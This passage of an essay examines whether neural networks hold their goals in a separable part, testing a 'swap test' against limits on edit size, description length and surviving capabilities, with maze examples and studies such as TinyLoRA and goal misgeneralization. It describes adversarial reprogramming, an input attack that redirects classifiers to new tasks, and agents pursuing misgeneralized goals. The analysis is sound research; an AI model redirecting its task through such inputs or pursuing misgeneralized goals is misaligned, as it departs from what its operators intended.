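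The other extreme is a network with random hidden neurons where only the output weights can change. *Phase Transition from Random Features to Fully Trainable Networks* (He, Lao and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in earlier work, approximating even one ReLU neuron this way could require the number of random neurons or the size of the output weights to grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Its own results suggest that making a small proportion of the hidden neurons trainable can help a lot. In one setting with five-dimensional inputs and badly matched random neurons, making 4.1 percent of them trainable improved the paper's error bound by 90 percent as much as making all of them trainable would.

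### Changing the task through the input

Researchers can sometimes redirect a network without changing any of its weights. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) used six image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They gave each classifier a new task by adding the same pattern to every input.

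One task was to count the white squares in a small image, which they placed in the middle of the pattern. They assigned one of the classifier's labels to each number in advance, so that "white shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten. The six classifiers then counted correctly between 97.6 and 99.99 percent of the time. With other patterns, the classifiers read handwritten digits with about 95 to 98 percent accuracy and sorted small colour photographs into ten classes with 59 to 69 percent accuracy. Scrambling the pixels of the digits made little difference, so the new images did not have to resemble photographs.

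The trick depends on the network being nonlinear. A linear model's output is one sum for the image plus another for the pattern, so the pattern can raise or lower the total but can't change how the model weighs the parts of the image. In a deep network, the pattern affects which neurons are active, and therefore how the network processes the image.

The definition used here counts a fixed addition to the input as an edit, so the demonstration is relevant to the swap test even though nothing was retrained. A photograph classifier that counts squares has clearly been redirected, but it would be odd to say that it used to aim at naming animals and now aims at counting, while the rest of it stayed the same.

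Elsayed and colleagues had much less success with untrained networks. On handwritten digits, five of the six random networks reached between 10 and 45 percent, where guessing would give about 10, though the sixth reached 93. They thought the cause might be something as simple as badly scaled random weights. Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, found evidence for this. Networks of this kind contain layers that rescale activity using averages recorded during training, and an untrained network has no useful averages. Englert and Lazić fed each random network a single batch of 50 random images to set them. The networks then reached between 72 and 92 percent on the digits, with all their weights still random. (They also combined the pattern with the image differently, so the scaling may not explain the whole improvement.)

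Englert and Lazić proved that a pattern can also work on random two-layer networks, for a simple task with two classes and a network no wider than its input. Their pattern acts like a set of biases on the first layer, reducing the activity of neurons that would hurt performance and leaving the helpful ones unchanged. This is similar to the method Williams and colleagues used.

Englert and Lazić also found a case where training prevents a network from being repurposed by adding a pattern to its input. When a two-layer network is trained for an unlimited time on a certain kind of neatly structured data, every active neuron ends up pointing in one of only two directions. If the meaning of the output labels is fixed, no input pattern then does much better than guessing on a range of new tasks. Suppose such a task has 784 inputs, each of which matches its class's pattern with probability 0.6.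 A majority vote over the inputs would almost always be right. But if the task points 120 degrees away from the direction that training favoured, their bound limits the network to about 51 percent accuracy, whatever pattern is added. This is a theorem about an idealised network, and Englert and Lazić left it to others to check whether long training has the same effect in practice. Still, it shows that a claim about every network can fail when only the input can be edited.

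### Finding the weights

None of the existence proofs guarantees that gradient descent will find the edit. Elsayed and colleagues could not tell whether their weaker results occurred because suitable patterns did not exist or because they were hard to find. *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks* (Chaudhari and Moura, 2026) makes the difference between existence and findability precise for networks with one hidden layer in which only the biases change.

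Chaudhari and Moura call the pattern of ReLU neurons that an input turns on or leaves off its activation code. Changing a neuron's bias slightly affects the output only for inputs that have the neuron on, and by the same amount for each of them. So if two inputs have the same code, gradient descent on the biases moves both outputs together. Suppose a network outputs 0.2 for one maze and 0.5 for another, the right answers are 1 and 0, and the two mazes share a code. If no neuron switches during training, the best gradient descent can do is add 0.15 to both outputs, giving 0.35 and 0.65, which are still the wrong way round. Better biases may well exist, but to reach them, some neuron would have to switch for one maze and not for the other.

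Chaudhari and Moura proved that, with the codes fixed, training can fit every possible set of answers if and only if the codes of the training inputs are linearly independent, which requires at least as many neurons as training examples. Width therefore helps training find weights that give the desired answers, as well as helping ensure that such weights exist, partly because two different inputs are less likely to share a code in a wider layer. But the new goal would also require the network to behave properly in held-out situations, which fitting the training examples does not guarantee.

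Training by reward can also fail because the mouse may never do what earns the reward. Suppose a network trained on the open five-by-five grid picks its most likely action 96 percent of the time and each of the other four 1 percent of the time. The mouse usually goes right, then up, then stays in the top right corner. Someone now rewards it only for reaching the bottom left. The shortest way there from the top right takes four moves left and four moves down, and each move has a probability of 1 percent. There are 70 such routes, each with a probability of 0.01⁸, so the chance of getting there in eight moves is about one in 140 trillion. If the mouse never gets a reward, the simplest methods don't change the weights at all.

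A sensible trainer would get around this by starting the mouse next to the bottom left corner, rewarding partial progress, or showing the network the correct moves directly. Since premise 2 asks only for some retraining, the objector can choose whichever method works. But a failed attempt at retraining is weak evidence that a network can't be redirected. Proving that suitable weights exist also provides little evidence that a given attempt will succeed. He and colleagues attribute the gap between their error bounds and their training results to limited data, the training method and the amount of training.

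### The premise that survives

The strong form of premise 2 fails for the mouse in the corridor, and for any network too small for the behaviour in question. It can also fail for larger networks if the retraining may touch only some of the weights. With all the weights open to change, something more modest remains:

> Premise 2 (restated). If a network's architecture can represent a policy that serves another goal, then some setting of its weights makes the network behave as that goal requires.

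This is close to true by definition, and it is enough for the objection because the bare test allows any method of finding the new weights. The objector must limit the conclusion to networks with room for a second goal, but these include every mouse network that someone can turn around by rotating its inputs and outputs, and probably every network anyone would want to test.

A defender could insist on counting only edits that ordinary training finds. Premise 2 would then be an empirical claim about particular networks, goals and training methods, and some networks might fail the test. But they might fail because the reward was too rare or the training too short, neither of which has anything to do with whether the network holds its goal in a separate part.

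## Limiting the size of the change

Flint allowed only microscopic changes when he defined retargetability, but Definition 1 dropped that restriction. The obvious way to rescue the swap test is to restore a limit on the size of the change. If a network stores its target in one part, a small edit should be enough to change the target, whereas replacing all of the network's habits should take a large one. But it is difficult to choose a measure of size, because an edit that is tiny by one measure can be enormous by another.

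### The number of weights

A tester might allow an edit to change at most ten weights. This excludes nothing unless there is also a limit on how precise each weight can be. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, shows that a smooth formula with one adjustable number α can reproduce any dataset to any accuracy:

*f*(*x*) = sin²(2^(*x*τ) arcsin √α), for *x* = 0, 1, 2, …

Here *x* is the position in the dataset and τ is the number of bits of accuracy. With different values of α, the formula produces outlines of animals, audio of a voice saying "Hello world" and small colour pictures.

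Boué starts with a simpler version of this formula, which also works for the mouse's 25-entry table on the five-by-five grid. Each action gets a three-digit binary code, such as 000 for right, 001 for left, 010 for up, 011 for down and 100 for stay. In the table that leads to the top right corner, the bottom row is right, right, right, right, up, or 000 000 000 000 010. Writing the codes of all 25 squares one after another behind a binary point gives one number, α, with 75 binary digits.

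Multiplying a binary number by 2 moves its digits one place to the left. To look up the three digits for square *k*, counting from zero, a program computes 2^(3*k*) × α, drops everything before the binary point, and reads the next three digits. For the fifth square, it moves the digits 12 places and reads 010, which means "up". Someone who wants the mouse to go to the bottom left instead can encode the other table as a new α, which overwrites every habit the mouse had by changing one number.

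The number α has to contain all the information in the table or dataset. Boué calculates that 1,000 data points with 8 bits each require about 8,000 bits, or 2,400 decimal digits. The method doesn't learn from or compress the data, so it can't predict points that α doesn't already encode. Boué takes this as a reason to doubt that counting parameters measures what a model can express.

Weights in real networks have limited precision, so storing the 75 bits of the mouse's table takes three 32-bit weights. Counting weights is therefore a crude way of counting bits. A limit on the number of weights changed can also exclude a clear case of a stored target. If a network kept a thousand copies of its target, changing the goal would require changing at least a thousand weights, even though the same two coordinates would go into every copy.

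### The distance that the weights move

The tester could instead limit how far retraining moves the weights. The distance moved is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the weights. Dividing this by the square root of the sum of the squared original weights gives the relative change, which the tester might limit to 1 percent.

In a wide enough network, even this allows almost any change in the output. Consider a network with one hidden layer of *m* ReLU neurons and the output

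*f*(*x*) = (1/√*m*) × Σ *b*ⱼ ReLU(*a*ⱼ · *x*).

Neuron *j* has a list of incoming weights *a*ⱼ and an output weight *b*ⱼ. Suppose the input *x* and every *a*ⱼ have length 1, each *b*ⱼ is +1 or −1 at random, and only the *a*ⱼ may change. The factor 1/√*m* keeps the output at a moderate size, since a sum of *m* terms with random signs typically grows like √*m*.

Someone can then raise the output for *x* by 1 as follows:

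1. About half of the neurons are on for this input, so *m*/2 neurons affect the output.
2. Move the incoming weights of each of these neurons by 2/√*m*, in the direction of *x* if its output weight is +1 and in the opposite direction if it is −1. Multiplied by the output weight, every neuron's change is then upward.
3. After the factor 1/√*m*, each neuron adds 2/*m* to the output, so *m*/2 of them add 1.
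4. The distance moved is √(*m*/2 × 4/*m*) = √2, whatever the width.
5. The original incoming weights have length √*m*, because there are *m* neurons with length 1 each. The relative change is therefore √2/√*m*.

The output always changes by 1, but the relative change is 10 percent with 200 neurons, 1 percent with 20,000 and 0.1 percent with two million. These figures leave out the few neurons that the change switches off.

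Redirecting a mouse requires changing the output in many situations at once, but a small weight change can do this in a wide enough network for any fixed list of sufficiently different situations. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2019), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, discuss results in which very wide networks fit all of their training examples while their weights hardly move. During this "lazy training", the network behaves like a linear approximation around its starting weights. A wide enough network could therefore learn the moves to a new corner in a thousand mazes and stay within the 1 percent limit, whether or not it had a goal slot.

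The effect depends on how the output is scaled. With a factor of 1/*m* instead of 1/√*m*, each active neuron in the calculation would have to move by 2, twice its own length, whatever the network's width. Chizat and colleagues argue that scale matters more than width. Multiplying the output of almost any model by a large constant makes its training lazy, provided that the output starts close to zero. A limit on distance therefore depends partly on how the network is parameterized. Similarly, multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by ten and dividing its output weight by ten leaves the network's behaviour unchanged but alters the distances between its settings.

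A defender of the distance limit could reply that practical networks don't train like this. Chizat and colleagues tested two widened convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition, on small photographs from ten classes. The networks classified 89.7 and 91.0 percent of new photographs correctly with normal training, but only 61.7 and 56.7 percent in the lazy regime, which was worse than some older linear methods. The lazily trained networks also did badly on the training photographs, which Chizat and colleagues attributed to the linear approximation being hard to optimise.

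This suggests that a network's weights usually have to move a long way for it to learn a difficult task well. But these networks started from random weights, while a fine-tuned network starts with useful features, so its weights might need to move much less. Even if a 1 percent limit excluded most retraining of one network, we would have no reason to expect the same limit to work for a network with a different width or scaling.

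### The change in the policy

Another approach is to ignore the weights and measure how much the policy changes. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single decision, it is

D(new ‖ old) = Σ new(*a*) × log₂(new(*a*)/old(*a*)),

where the sum runs over the possible actions *a*, and new(*a*) and old(*a*) are their probabilities after and before the edit. Suppose a network picks its favourite of five actions 96 percent of the time and each of the others 1 percent of the time. Changing its favourite from right to left gives a divergence of about 6.3 bits.

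A limit on KL divergence can't separate a planner with a new target from a table with new entries, because the divergence is the same for both if their policies match before and after the edit. The limit can also exclude a planner with an obvious goal slot. If the planner always goes right from some square, its old probability of going left there is zero, so a new target that makes it go left produces an infinite divergence. A successful goal swap often should change behaviour a great deal, and the limit would favour new goals that resemble the old one.

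*Learning telic-controllable state representations* (Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin, 2024) uses KL divergence in a definition that at first looks close to the swap test. It describes a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over experiences, where an experience is a sequence of observations and actions. A telic state (from the Greek *telos*, meaning end) is a class of distributions that the agent ranks equally. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) gives the example of a walk to the park. If you only want to get there, all routes belong to one telic state, but if you also want coffee on the way, the routes that pass a café form a separate one.

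A goal's set of telic states is telic-controllable, for a default policy π₀ and a limit δ, if for every telic state *S* there is a finite sequence of policies π₀, π₁, …, π_N such that

- D(P(π_(t+1)) ‖ P(π_t)) ≤ δ for each step, where P(π) is the distribution of experiences that policy π produces, and
- P(π_N) belongs to *S*.

The condition is that the agent can reach every telic state through policy updates that are each small enough. In the 2024 paper's example, an agent takes 30 random steps along a line and prefers to end near position 2 and avoid the area around −2. If policy changes are limited to one bit per time step, a suitable policy is within reach of the default one. When the preferred region moves to 2.5, no suitable policy is within reach. The paper's algorithm then adds an intermediate telic state that the agent can reach first and from which it can reach the new region.

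The definition describes how agents with limited resources could adapt when goals shift, and Amir and colleagues don't offer it as a test for goal slots. It wouldn't work as one, partly because it limits each update but allows any finite number of them. In the example with five actions, the probability of going left can rise from 1 percent to 27, then 82, then 96, with most of the increase coming from the probability of going right. Each step has a divergence of less than one bit, and the three add up to only 2.1 bits, compared with 6.3 bits for making the same change at once. Limiting the total divergence wouldn't help much either if splitting a change into steps makes the total smaller.

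The definition also has a different purpose from the swap test. When a telic state is out of reach, the algorithm revises the goal by adding a stepping stone, whereas a swap test has to keep the new goal fixed and check whether an edit makes the network pursue it.

### The number of bits

Boué's example suggests measuring an edit by the length of its description. This requires a decoder, a fixed procedure that turns each short description into a single edit. There are 2^*k* descriptions with *k* bits, so for a given network and decoder, they can produce at most 2^*k* edited networks and therefore at most 2^*k* policies.

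Suppose a mouse's world has 10,000 states, depending on where the mouse is and which doors are open. Its target can be any of 1,024 cells. If the mouse has a register that stores the target, ten bits are enough to change its goal, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If it has a table that lists one of four actions for each state, rewriting the table takes two bits per state, or 20,000 bits. Ten-bit descriptions can specify at most 1,024 of the 2^20,000 possible tables.

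This limit works better than the others because a short edit can't store the right behaviour for many separate situations. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 situations at random, and an edit passes only if the network does the right thing in all of them. An edit that goes wrong in at least 2 percent of situations passes with probability at most 0.98^1,000, or about 1.7 in a billion. There are only 1,024 edits of ten bits, so the chance that any such faulty edit passes is less than two in a million. The same calculation gives no assurance for edits of 20,000 bits, because there are so many that some will be right in the 1,000 situations and wrong elsewhere.

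Researchers have found surprisingly short edits that improve language models. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7.6 billion weights, on mathematical word problems. Their method, TinyLoRA, is a smaller relative of low-rank adaptation. It replaces a weight matrix *W* with

*W*′ = *W* + *U*Σ(*v*₁*P*₁ + … + *v*ᵤ*P*ᵤ)*V*ᵀ.

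The matrices *U*, Σ and *V* come from the strongest directions of *W*, and the matrices *P*₁ to *P*ᵤ are random and stay fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers *v*₁ to *v*ᵤ, which many layers can share. The smallest version that did well had 13 of these numbers, which took up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. These 13 numbers can alter almost every weight in the layers they affect, so this would count as an enormous edit under a limit on the number of changed weights.

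With 13 trained numbers, the model solved about 91 percent of the problems in GSM8K, a popular test set. Morris and colleagues put the untrained model at 76 percent in their text, but their table of results lists it at 88.2 percent and gives 76.0 for a smaller model with three billion weights. In the table, training raised the score from 88.2 to 91.8 percent, a gain of 3.6 percentage points. The gain was larger on harder problems. The average over six sets of problems, including GSM8K, rose from 40.3 to 50.1 percent, while fine-tuning all of the weights instead raised it to 55.2 percent.

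Morris and colleagues got these results with reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for correct final answers. Supervised training on worked solutions needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do equally well. The researchers think this is because a worked solution contains many details that don't matter for the answer, and the model can't distinguish them from the ones that do. A reward provides at most one bit per attempt, but that bit depends only on whether the final answer is correct.

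Larger models needed smaller updates to get most of the benefit of full fine-tuning. If this trend holds for other kinds of edit, a fixed limit in bits would become looser as networks grow. For example, a limit of 1,000 bits might rule out useful retraining of a small network but allow a lot of it in a large one.

TinyLoRA improves a skill and doesn't swap a goal, since the model is supposed to solve the problem both before and after training. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have had the knowledge it needed and that training mostly changed its style, for example by making its answers longer. Qwen models may also have seen similar problems during their original training, and the results cover only mathematics. Still, the experiment shows that 208 bits can change what a large network does across thousands of situations.

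Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, measured complete descriptions of such edits. They fine-tuned a model with four billion weights separately for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The descriptions were between 3,426 and 7,987 bits long. They then used a more refined version of the counting argument to guarantee, with 95 percent confidence, a minimum accuracy on new problems of the same kind. For mathematics, the edit had 7,726 bits and there were 456,285 training problems. The main penalty for possible memorisation is then

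√(7,726 × ln 2/(2 × 456,285)) ≈ 0.077,

or 7.7 percentage points. With an ordinary low-rank edit to the same model, the penalty was so large that the guarantee said nothing.

### What the decoder may contain

When a ten-bit edit produces competent behaviour in 10,000 states, most of that competence must come from outside the edit. It could come from the network, which is what the swap test is meant to detect, or from the decoder.

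Suppose the decoder contains a map of the mouse's world and a route planner. Someone enters the number of a cell, and the decoder works out the best action in each of the 10,000 states and writes them all into the table. The edit's description is now ten bits long, as it would be for a mouse with a register, even though this mouse still has only a table and the decoder did all the planning.

Retraining can also serve as a decoder. A program could take a cell's number, set up a reward for reaching that cell, and train the network in a simulator with a fixed sequence of random numbers. The cell's number would then describe the edit, however many weights the training changed. Every successful retraining to reach a cell would count as a ten-bit edit, and the trivialization objection would again apply in full.

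The tester therefore has to fix the decoder before anyone chooses the new goal. Zhu and colleagues follow a similar rule. Their decoder includes the positions of the trained numbers, the random matrices and the decomposition of the original weights. They count none of this towards the length of an edit because it is the same for every edit. But they tried ten versions of the last step, which rounds the trained numbers to a few levels, and picked the best one afterwards. They added four bits to each description to record which of the ten they used.

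The decoder must be fixed beforehand, and it must not contain a planner, a model of the environment, or stored results of using them, such as 1,024 finished tables. Without this second condition, the map, the planner and the simulator could all be in the decoder from the start. The decoder may contain facts about where things are in the network. For example, if a researcher has studied the mouse network and found its register, a decoder that writes ten bits into that register is legitimate.

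Counting the decoder's own length as well would probably exclude a detailed simulator of a complicated world but not a planner for a simple maze, so it probably couldn't replace this ban. A route planner can be a short program, and a small maze has a short map. If the two together take 5,000 bits and the tester tries all 1,024 goals, they add only about five bits per goal.

The size of the change will still depend partly on the decoder. The length of the shortest description depends on the language used, but people often ignore this because switching languages adds at most a constant. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments*, doubts that we can always ignore the constant. We can't ignore it here, because a language with a built-in planner for the mouse's world shortens a 20,000-bit edit to ten bits.

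### Comparing the edit with the goal

Any particular limit in bits is hard to justify, such as 500 rather than 5,000. A better proposal is to compare the length of the edit with the length of the new goal's description. Naming one of 1,024 cells takes ten bits. A mouse with a register needs a ten-bit edit to change its goal to that cell, while rewriting the table for the same goal takes 20,000 bits, or 2,000 times as much.

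The idea fits an argument about simplicity that Carlsmith discusses when considering which goals training would favour. In a toy model by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, a system's complexity is roughly the sum of the complexities of its world model, its optimisation procedure and its goal. Two systems that differ only in their "goal slot" share the first two parts. If the world model already contains the concept of pleasure, for example, a new goal of pursuing pleasure only needs a pointer to that concept, something like "go for that", rather than a full account of what pleasure is.

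Carlsmith estimates that if the world model contains 2^50 concepts that could become goals, an efficient system of such pointers needs at most 50 bits per pointer on average, because each concept can be given a different 50-bit string. At one weight per bit, that is one twenty-billionth of a model with a trillion weights. If a network has a goal slot, then, giving it a new goal requires changing only the bits that describe the goal. Carlsmith doubts that we should rely on this toy model, since real systems may pursue goals in a messier way, and some goals may require extra reasoning machinery.

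Different goals need different edits. If all 1,024 cells are equally likely to be the new target, and each edit's description shows where it ends, the edits can't average less than ten bits. An edit as short as the goal's description is therefore about as good as possible, and the tester can measure how much longer a network's edit is.

Testing a single new goal isn't enough, because the edit that produces it can be short by luck. Rotating the first-layer weights and swapping the outputs redirects any mouse network from the top right corner to the bottom left, even if the network has only habits. A decoder that can rotate and reflect a network needs three bits to choose among the eight possibilities, and it contains no planner. But by the counting argument, this trick can reach at most eight of the 1,024 cells, so it will rarely help if the tester draws new targets at random after fixing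 the decoder.

Switching to a new target can also take few bits because the new target is close to the old one. For example, a table might send the mouse right across an open grid of 32 by 32 squares until it reaches the last column, and then up to the top right corner. Each changed entry takes ten bits to identify its square and three bits to specify the new action.

| New target | Entries to change | Edit to the table | Edit to a register |
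|---|---|---|---|
| The square just below the corner | 2 | 26 bits | 10 bits |
| A random square, by any route | about 32 | about 416 bits | 10 bits |
| A random square, by a shortest route | about 500 | 3,072 bits | 10 bits |

Moving the target to the nearby square changes the actions only at the corner and the new target. If the target moves to a random square, most of the old entries can stay as long as detours are acceptable, because the mouse can still go right to the last column, move along it to the target's row, and then go left. If the mouse has to take a shortest route, so many entries change that rewriting the entire table, at three bits per square, takes fewer bits than listing the changes.

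Even a good result over many random goals doesn't guarantee that the network has a planner. For the world with 10,000 states, a network could contain 1,024 complete tables and a ten-bit switch that selects one of them. At 20,000 bits each, the tables would fit into 640,000 weights of 32 bits. The switch counts as a goal slot because someone can change it without rebuilding anything, but the goals share hardly any machinery. A network trained to reach only one target is unlikely to contain all these tables, though one trained on many targets might contain something like them.

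A network that has a slot for its goal may also need a long edit. If it has no concept of the new goal, the edit has to add the concept as well as make the slot point to it. For example, a mouse network that recognises walls and corners may have no representation of "the square furthest from any wall", even if it can plan a route to any square it represents. The comparison is therefore fair only for goals that the network can already represent, and finding out which ones those are requires some knowledge of its internals.

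### The effort of finding an edit

Training effort may be more practical to measure than any of these, since a tester can count training steps or hours of computing, but it mostly reflects how hard an edit was to find rather than how large it was. The code for a four-digit lock is short, yet a stranger may need 10,000 attempts to open it. Likewise, researchers might work for years to find a network's target register and then change the goal with ten bits. Copying another network's weights over the old ones takes almost no effort but replaces the whole system.

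The amount of training needed to swap a goal also depends on the trainer's method, since demonstrations can succeed quickly where a reward the network rarely receives fails. A limit on training steps would therefore make the test's result depend on which method the trainer used.

Zhu and colleagues put a lot of effort into finding short edits. They first trained a large edit by reinforcement learning, then trained a TinyLoRA edit to imitate the resulting model word by word. On the mathematics problems, this gave rewards about 10 percent higher than training the TinyLoRA edit directly for the same number of steps. On average, the final edits were 14,796 times more compressible than the large ones. Zhu and colleagues could ignore how much effort the search took because their guarantee depends only on the final edit's length and performance.

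Ignoring the search is reasonable for the swap test too, but it makes a negative result hard to trust. Finding an edit shows that the shortest one is no longer than that, but generally the only way to show that no shorter edit exists is to try every shorter one. That is easy with ten bits, but with 208 bits there are about 4 × 10⁶² possibilities. A hasty tester might conclude that a network needs 5,000 bits for a new goal when a more patient one would have found an edit with 50.

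### Whether any threshold is arbitrary

Comparing the length of the edit with the length of the goal's description gives a clear answer when the two are about equal or when the edit is thousands of times longer. Many real networks will probably fall in between. Suppose a mouse has a planner with a target register but uses 100 learned table entries as shortcuts near its old target. Changing the register takes ten bits, and rewriting the shortcuts at three bits each takes another 300. The edit is then 31 times as long as the goal's description.

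No calculation shows whether 31 is low enough to pass. A tester could report the ratio instead of a verdict, much as Krakovna and Kumar treat retargetability as a matter of degree. That avoids an arbitrary threshold and still distinguishes between networks, which the bare test doesn't. But the tester would then have no yes-or-no answer to whether the mouse has a separable goal.

The ratio also depends on how well the mouse has to perform after the edit. If someone changes the register but not the shortcuts, the edit is ten bits long and the ratio is 1. The mouse then finds its new target from most of the maze but follows the old shortcuts whenever it comes near the old target. Before limiting the size of the edit, the tester has to decide how much of the mouse's old ability must survive it.

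## Requiring that capabilities survive the change

A mouse that used to reach its corner in 95 mazes out of 100 and finds its new one in 40 has lost much of its skill along with its old goal. A defender of the swap test can refuse to count such a case:

> Definition 2 (the swap test with surviving capabilities). A system that pursues a goal *G* has a separable goal if some edit would make it pursue a different goal *G*′ with the skill it had when it pursued *G*.

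This excludes random networks, which have no skill to carry over to a new goal.

The definition should also exclude a lookup table that someone refills, but whether it does depends on how we read "the skill it had". Take the table that sends the mouse to the top right corner of the five-by-five grid. If someone rewrites only the ten entries in the bottom two rows, the mouse goes to the bottom left from those ten squares but still goes to the top right from the other 15, so the table fails. If someone rewrites all 25 entries, the mouse scores as well as before, but none of the entries that produced its old score remain. To exclude this table, the tester has to check whether the mouse still uses its old skill, which requires knowing what a skill is.

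### What counts as a capability

A system can keep its skills while it pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in a certain order in a landscape full of obstacles. During training it could follow a bot that knew the order. When the researchers replaced this bot with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still navigated past all the obstacles, but it followed the new bot and collected one penalty after another, even though it could observe its own rewards. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and couldn't do anything useful.

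*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a game-playing agent that still got through its levels but no longer went for the coins. This is the kind of evidence that Definition 2 calls for, because the skill is visible whichever goal it serves, though it isn't a goal swap, since nobody edited the agent. Such evidence is harder to get for classifiers. The same paper notes that failures of capability and failures of goal are difficult to separate in supervised learning. If a tiny change to a photograph makes a classifier call a cat a toaster, the classifier may have failed to see the cat, or it may have skilfully followed a cue that people don't care about.

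Shah and colleagues admit that capabilities are quite challenging to define in a neural network. They provisionally use the definition mentioned earlier, that a model is capable of a task if it needs only a little tuning to do it, compared with learning it from scratch. The tuning can be a better prompt or fine-tuning on a small amount of data. They say that a model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does the task well without any tuning, so the goals that fit its behaviour are the capabilities it shows untuned.

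This definition makes the condition partly circular. If an untrained network needs 100,000 practice runs to learn the way to the bottom left, and the trained mouse network needs only 2,000, then by the definition the mouse was capable of reaching the bottom left all along. The tester wanted to know whether the retraining succeeded because the mouse already had the skill, but under this definition, already having the skill means little more than being quick to retrain. Definition 2 then adds only a demand for speed to the bare test.

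A demand for speed excludes the 25-entry table, because changing 25 entries is as much work as filling in 25 blank ones. But a network can learn a skill quickly without already having it, just as a Spanish speaker can learn French quickly. Shah and colleagues wanted the definition for a different purpose, to distinguish a system that could have pursued the intended goal from one that was incompetent, and they hope that someone will find a better definition.

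Capability is easier to define for a system with separate parts. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans with a transition model, which predicts what each action leads to, and a reward model, which scores the results. Improving the transition model makes the policy plan more competently, but toward the wrong goal if the reward model is biased. A mouse built this way keeps its skill after an edit if its predictions stay accurate, and a tester can check that without mentioning any corner. But we already know that this mouse keeps its goal in the reward model, so we don't need the swap test for it.

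### Measuring capabilities on smaller tasks

Another way to reduce the circularity is to measure capabilities on small tasks and use them to predict how well the system could do on a larger one. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, did this to find out how fully language models use their abilities for a goal given in the prompt. Their measure is

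GD(π, *c*, *R*) = (E[*R*(π)] − E[*R*(π₀)]) / (max E[*R*(π′)] − E[*R*(π₀)]).

Here E[*R*(π)] is the average reward that the model's policy π gets on the task, and π₀ is a policy that acts at random. The maximum is over all policies π′ with the same relevant capabilities *c* as the model. A score of 0 means the model does no better than chance, and 1 means it does as well as its capabilities allow, even if that is far from perfect.

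In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two of five blocks. Each block was between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The model could measure blocks as often as it wanted, with a typical error of 10 percent per measurement. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, while the best two of five average 17.5. If a model could average 17.2 centimetres by measuring as well as it can, but its towers average 16.1, its score is (16.1 − 15)/(17.2 − 15) = 0.5.

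To estimate the figure that corresponds to 17.2, Everitt and colleagues had each model estimate the height of a single block in a separate task, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made the same errors but always stacked the two blocks it estimated to be tallest, and ran it for thousands of towers. In other tasks, the models had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, or build such towers while some of their actions went wrong at random.

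In tests of eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025, most didn't make full use of their capabilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, though even they seemed to fall somewhat short when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, then went ahead without them. Encouragement in the prompt helped, but it didn't close the gap between what the models could do and what they did.

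The scores also differed from plain performance. No model was perfect at planning and building two equal towers, but the two leaders scored very high on that task because they did about as well as their results on the smaller tasks predicted. The ranking of the models was roughly the same across tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something about the models and not just the tasks. However, all of the tasks involved stacking blocks, and newer models may well do better.

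A tester could borrow this method for Definition 2 by measuring the mouse's smaller skills, such as getting round a wall or through a door, before and after the edit. She would need to compare these skills directly, because the score may not drop when they are lost. If retraining ruined the mouse's ability to get through doors, its actual performance and its best achievable performance would fall together, and the score could stay near 1.

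The method works best for systems that accept their task as an input, such as a language model that can be asked to estimate the height of a block. A mouse network that only ever heads for the top right has no such input. A tester could put a door between the mouse and its corner, but she would then be measuring how well it opens doors in pursuit of the old goal. Even for language models, measuring capability still depends on goals, though smaller ones than the goal under test, because estimating a height is itself a goal. Everitt and colleagues assume that small tasks demand less goal-directedness than large ones. If a model also fails to make a full effort on the small task, the method underestimates its capability.

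### Skills made for one goal

Some skills are useful for only one goal, and a system can lose them even if its goal is easy to change. For example, Stockfish's endgame table wouldn't help it maximize pawns. Taken literally, that goal is trivial, since a player starts with eight pawns and can't gain any. A better version would be to have as many pawns as possible left after 60 moves. A commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* raised this case and also worried about the rules Stockfish uses to judge a position without searching to the end of the game.

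Those rules estimate whether a move is likely to win. The new goal would need rules that estimate how many pawns will survive, and it isn't obvious that equally good ones exist. The commenter thought finding them would probably take "an entirely parallel learning process". Such rules can speed up a search enormously, so a search would perform far worse without them.

Wentworth is less worried because some rules of thumb don't depend on the goal. His example is straight-line distance in a maze, which ignores the walls and is easy to calculate from any square to the target. A mouse in column 2 and row 3 with a target in column 10 and row 9 is √(8² + 6²) = 10 squares away. If someone moves the target to column 2 and row 9, the same formula gives 6. A search can use this distance to decide which squares to explore first, whatever the target is.

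Both kinds of rule exist, and training for a single goal can favour the kind that fails the swap test. In a fixed maze of 1,024 cells, a table of the number of steps from each cell to one target has 1,024 entries. It guides the mouse perfectly but is useless once the target moves. A table of the steps between every pair of cells works for all targets but has 1,024² entries, about a million. If training rewards only one target, the larger table takes about a thousand times as much storage and earns no extra reward.

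One commenter asked why training wouldn't build in rules specific to a search's final goal if that goal never changes. Wentworth answered that the search also has to solve subproblems, so general rules help even then. The commenter accepted that a learned program could work this way but still expected real systems to be much more tuned to what they were trained on.

I expect the answer to depend on what varies during training. If every maze has different walls, a table of exact distances is useless even for the old target, so a general rule has the advantage. In chess, the board and the aim of winning are always the same, so specialised rules are useful.

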